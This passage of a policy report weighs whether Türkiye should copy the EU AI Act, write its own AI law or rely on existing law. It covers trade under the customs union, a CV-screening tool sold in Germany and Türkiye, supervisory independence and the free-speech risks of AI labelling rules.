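The ministry is also considering a separate offence of creating images or recordings that depict people without their consent. It would partly overlap with the EU's new ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images. The Turkish offence would punish the person who makes the image, apparently even if the image is not intimate. The EU ban also covers companies that market such systems without reasonable safeguards. The package might also include age limits for AI tools, which have no direct equivalent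 in the Act.

A smaller change could come without a vote in parliament. In late 2025 the Trade Ministry's Advertising Board consulted the public on draft rules that would require advertisers to disclose their use of AI and forbid them from presenting an AI-generated person as someone with real experience of a product. The rules were not yet in force when Chambers described them in spring 2026.

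## How closely Türkiye should follow EU rules

Türkiye could follow the AI Act closely, write its own law, or rely on existing laws for now. The case for following the EU is strongest for goods that contain AI, because the customs union already commits Türkiye to EU product rules. It is weaker for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where a matching law would protect people in Türkiye but do little for exports.

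### Following the AI Act for trade and accession

Türkiye's Directorate for EU Affairs makes the trade argument in the government's accession plan, where it presents the by-law on products containing AI partly as a way to keep product safety law aligned with the EU's.

Tariff-free trade is of limited use to manufacturers who must have their goods retested across the border. Under the 1995 decision that completed the customs union, once Türkiye has put the EU's rules for a product into force, trade in that product follows those rules. Turkish testing bodies already certify some products, such as lifts, for the whole EU market on this basis. If the EU adds AI requirements to a product and Türkiye does not, Turkish manufacturers will still have to meet them to export to the EU, and they may have to pay a testing body there to confirm that they comply.

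The EU is Türkiye's largest trading partner and its main source of foreign investment, as the European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Türkiye* (2026) notes. But most of the goods traded contain no AI, so the total value of trade is a poor measure of what is at stake. The trade argument also does not apply to most software sold as a service, which the customs union excludes. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and opposition presidential candidate, has called for urgent talks on modernising the customs union, partly to keep Türkiye close to EU standards. If a modernised customs union covered services, the trade case for following the rest of the Act would be much stronger.

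Accession is a weaker reason to follow the Act. In its June 2026 resolution, adopted by 381 votes to 107 with 171 abstentions, the European Parliament insisted that the accession process cannot restart without tangible progress on democracy and the rule of law. Copying the AI Act in full would not meet that condition, though it would leave Türkiye with less to do if the talks resumed.

The government nevertheless cites its alignment with EU law in its own defence. Responding to the European Commission's *Türkiye 2025 Report* (2025), the Turkish foreign ministry pointed to the level of alignment the country had reached despite "political and unjust obstacles", according to BTA's *Turkiye Rejects Rule-of-Law Findings in European Commission's Progress Report*.

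### Example: selling a CV-screening tool in Germany and Türkiye

The Act affects Turkish companies whatever Türkiye's parliament decides. *Following the EU's AI Act?* (2024), a journal article on Turkish AI regulation, cites the Act's reach beyond the EU and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries.

Suppose an Istanbul firm makes software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It sells the tool to an employer in Germany and an employer in Türkiye, each hiring for jobs in its own country. The Act classes such a tool as high-risk. It might make an exception for a tool that only reformatted CVs, but not for one that profiles applicants.

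| | Sale to the German employer | Sale to the Turkish employer |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act today | Bans; any chatbot for applicants must identify itself as AI | None |
| Duties under the Act from 2 December 2027 | All high-risk duties, unless the exemption for existing systems applies | None |
| Who assesses the tool before sale | The firm itself, once the high-risk duties apply | Nobody has to |
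| Who supervises | German market surveillance authority | No AI supervisor; the data protection authority for personal data |

To sell the tool in Germany, the firm will have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data and documentation, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it. Before selling it, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, register it in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU. The German employer has separate duties, including telling applicants that it uses such a system.

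The firm could put off most of this work by selling the tool in Germany before 2 December 2027 and relying on the exemption for existing systems. The exemption may not last long in practice, because replacing the AI model that ranks applicants would probably count as a significant design change and end it.

Some of the enforcement risk already exists, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles. A tool that tried to read applicants' emotions from video interviews, for example, would probably break a ban that has applied since February 2025.

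If the Istanbul firm had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties would be €60,000 (3% of turnover), and losing the German market might well cost it more than that.

The Act would cover the Turkish sale only if the tool's results were intended for use in the EU, for instance if the Turkish employer was recruiting for an office in Berlin. Otherwise Turkish law applies, which already lets people object to an unfavourable result based solely on automated analysis of their data. A rejected applicant in Ankara could object only after the decision, and perhaps not at all if a manager had looked at the ranking. Nothing requires the firm to test the tool for bias before selling it in Türkiye.

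A Turkish law that matched the Act would fill that gap. The firm could reuse most of the documentation it had prepared for Germany, and its competitors at home would face the same costs. The firm would still have all its duties in the EU, and a declaration made under Turkish law would not replace the EU one.

The Act lets providers assess hiring software themselves, wherever they are based, so it hardly matters for this tool whether the EU would accept a Turkish conformity assessment. Most of the export benefit of a matching law lies in products such as medical devices with built-in AI, where acceptance matters a great deal because they often need an assessment by an outside body. The Act lets bodies outside the EU do this work only if the EU has an agreement with their country. The customs union could provide the basis for an agreement, but Türkiye would first have to adopt equivalent rules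 and the EU would have to accept them as equivalent.

The firm might also face restrictions on data transfers, which no AI law would remove. If the German employer sends CVs to a server in Istanbul, EU data protection law requires additional safeguards, because the EU has not recognised Turkish data protection as adequate. *Digital transformation*, a June 2026 report by Mensi and Mitov for a joint committee of EU and Turkish civil society, employers and trade unions, warns that the remaining differences between the two systems may hinder data flows. Data protection reform could help a software exporter more than an AI law would.

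### Writing a law for Türkiye

In its 860-page draft report, which appears to date from early 2026, the parliamentary AI commission warns against copying foreign rules and calls for legislation that fits Türkiye's social, economic and security needs. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*, the report also proposes a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission on advanced technologies.

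The members want Türkiye to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and they count regulatory barriers among the country's weaknesses. They also worry about privacy and cybersecurity in health care, students' data and incompatible systems in schools, and, in defence, terrorist organisations using AI. A general law copied from the EU would not deal with the defence risk, since the AI Act excludes military uses.

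The main drawback of a distinctive law is its cost to exporters. If Türkiye required different tests or records for hiring software than the EU does, the Istanbul firm would have to prepare two sets. A Turkish rule may also be less precise than the EU rule it replaces. The parliamentary commission proposes to ban AI systems that manipulate people's will or push them into acting as they otherwise would not. The AI Act bans such manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Without that limit, the Turkish ban could cover much ordinary advertising.

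Mensi and Mitov describe EU digital law as "a toolbox" for Türkiye and recommend gradual convergence, inspired by the AI Act but adapted to national priorities. They also want policymakers to consider what compliance would cost small businesses. Their compromise is probably the most practical approach. Türkiye could use the Act's definitions and technical requirements wherever its companies export, and choose its own institutions and priority sectors.

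The government has moved partly in this direction. Its AI Action Plan sets out three levels of duties and also stresses "digital sovereignty", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches artificial intelligence action plan*. The government did not adopt the parliamentary commission's proposal for a national authority.

### Relying on existing law

Türkiye already regulates AI to some extent through general laws and the authorities that apply them. The data protection authority published a guide on generative AI in November 2025 and a further guide in March 2026. The competition authority announced an inquiry into the whole AI sector on 7 April 2026, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Turkish Competition Authority Launches Sector Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

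This approach has advantages. The authorities already have staff and legal powers, and they can revise a guide much faster than parliament can amend a law. The general laws are also moving closer to the EU's. Parliament has amended the data protection law since 2024, and Mensi and Mitov compare the new rules on transfers abroad to those of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

However, each authority deals with only part of the problem. In the hiring example, the data protection authority could ask whether the employer was entitled to process the CVs. The competition authority could act if the software company abused a dominant position. Neither would normally check, before the tool was sold, whether it ranked women below equally qualified men. Banks have a regulator that can set rules for their AI, but there is no such regulator for recruitment software.

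Guides also depend on companies' willingness to act on them. Mensi and Mitov cite a business survey in which 88% of companies said they followed AI ethics and regulation closely, but they say this awareness has not yet led to formal governance structures. In another survey they cite, 66% of AI users were worried about unethical use and 62.7% feared misuse of their personal data. Guidance is a reasonable stopgap while the government drafts a law, but it will not protect these users as well as binding rules would.

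### How EU bodies judge Türkiye's progress

In its 2025 report, the European Commission asked Türkiye to "continue aligning" with the AI Act and to set up the structure needed to enforce it. The word "continue" overstates Türkiye's progress, since the country had no binding AI rules. The Commission cited the 2030 Industry and Technology Strategy of March 2025 as progress, but that strategy makes AI capacity and applications a priority, which is not evidence of alignment with a law that regulates AI.

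The Commission was more critical of the institutions. It found that abolishing the Digital Transformation Office had disrupted the coordination of digital policy, and that the new Cybersecurity Presidency was not yet operational. The report covers the year to 1 September 2025, so it does not include the accession plan or the AI Action Plan.

In an advisory report written nine months after that period ended, Mensi and Mitov conclude more bluntly that Türkiye has no binding equivalent of the AI Act. They recommend regular exchanges between the EU and Türkiye on AI standards and risk management, and suggest that the EU consider including Türkiye in a common European AI project.

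The Commission issued its next assessment of Türkiye on 4 November 2026 (European Commission, *2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership*, 2026). The public argument that followed was about politics. The Commission found that legal action against elected officials, the opposition and civil society had intensified, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye rejects EU report's political assessments*. Chapter 10 of the 2026 report should show whether the Commission regards the new action plan as a step towards the enforcement structure it asked for.

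### The EU's changes to its own Act

One objection to following the EU is that its rules keep changing. According to *Significant Amendments to the EU AI Act*, by Ünsal Özden, Birengel and colleagues, EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The approval came less than five weeks before the first high-risk duties were due to start. If Türkiye had copied the original timetable, its companies might have had to comply more than a year before their European competitors.

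The EU postponed the high-risk duties but did not abandon them. The delay is a good argument against copying the EU's dates, but a weaker one against copying its requirements. Türkiye could put the bans, people's rights and the regulators' powers in a law, and leave dates and technical details to by-laws, which are easier to update. The drawback is that the government would control more of the content, with less scrutiny from parliament.

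### Independent supervision

A copied law could also fail if the authorities that apply it lack independence. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially. The European Commission found in 2025 that most regulatory authorities in Türkiye are directly linked to the Presidency. It also criticised the telecommunications regulator's lack of financial and administrative independence.

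The problem is most serious where the state itself uses AI. If a citizen complained about a police facial recognition system, they would be asking one part of the executive to restrain another, because the Cybersecurity Presidency both helps to regulate AI and coordinates its use in public institutions. A safety inspector checking a lift made by a private company is less likely to face this conflict.

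Mensi and Mitov see the transfer of digital policy to the Cybersecurity Presidency as a shift towards security. They also find it unclear how far civil society, universities and businesses take part in Turkish digital policymaking, and urge the government to involve them throughout.

The government has rejected the Commission's political criticisms in general, but does not appear to have answered the concern about AI supervisors. Administrative skill does not seem to be the obstacle, since the Commission called the Turkish institutions in charge of EU integration well staffed and effective.

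### Content rules and freedom of expression

Rules on AI-generated content could become another means of restricting speech. The European Commission wants Türkiye to revise its social media, disinformation and cybersecurity laws because they are incompatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also found that the broadcasting regulator almost exclusively fines independent and opposition media. Reporters Without Borders ranked Türkiye 159th of 180 countries in its 2025 press freedom index, which the European Parliament cited in a resolution.

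These criticisms concern existing laws and practice, but some of the AI bills in parliament would work in similar ways. Their provisions include a six-hour deadline for removing certain content and a link between unlabelled AI content and the crime of spreading misleading information. Someone who posted an AI-generated cartoon of a minister without a label might therefore be prosecuted. The AI Act allows the label on an obviously satirical deepfake to be discreet enough not to spoil the work, and does not make a missing label a crime.

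The provisions that pose the greatest risk to free speech are mostly Turkish additions to the European model. Following the Act closely would keep them out of Turkish law, but an authority could still enforce even a well-drafted labelling rule selectively against the government's critics.

A Turkish law published on 1 May 2026 prohibits social media platforms from serving children under 15, which Mensi and Mitov consider consistent with emerging European debates on children's digital rights. The Justice Ministry is now considering labelling rules, and the points to watch are whether they include an exception for satire and whether a missing label leads to a fine or a criminal charge.
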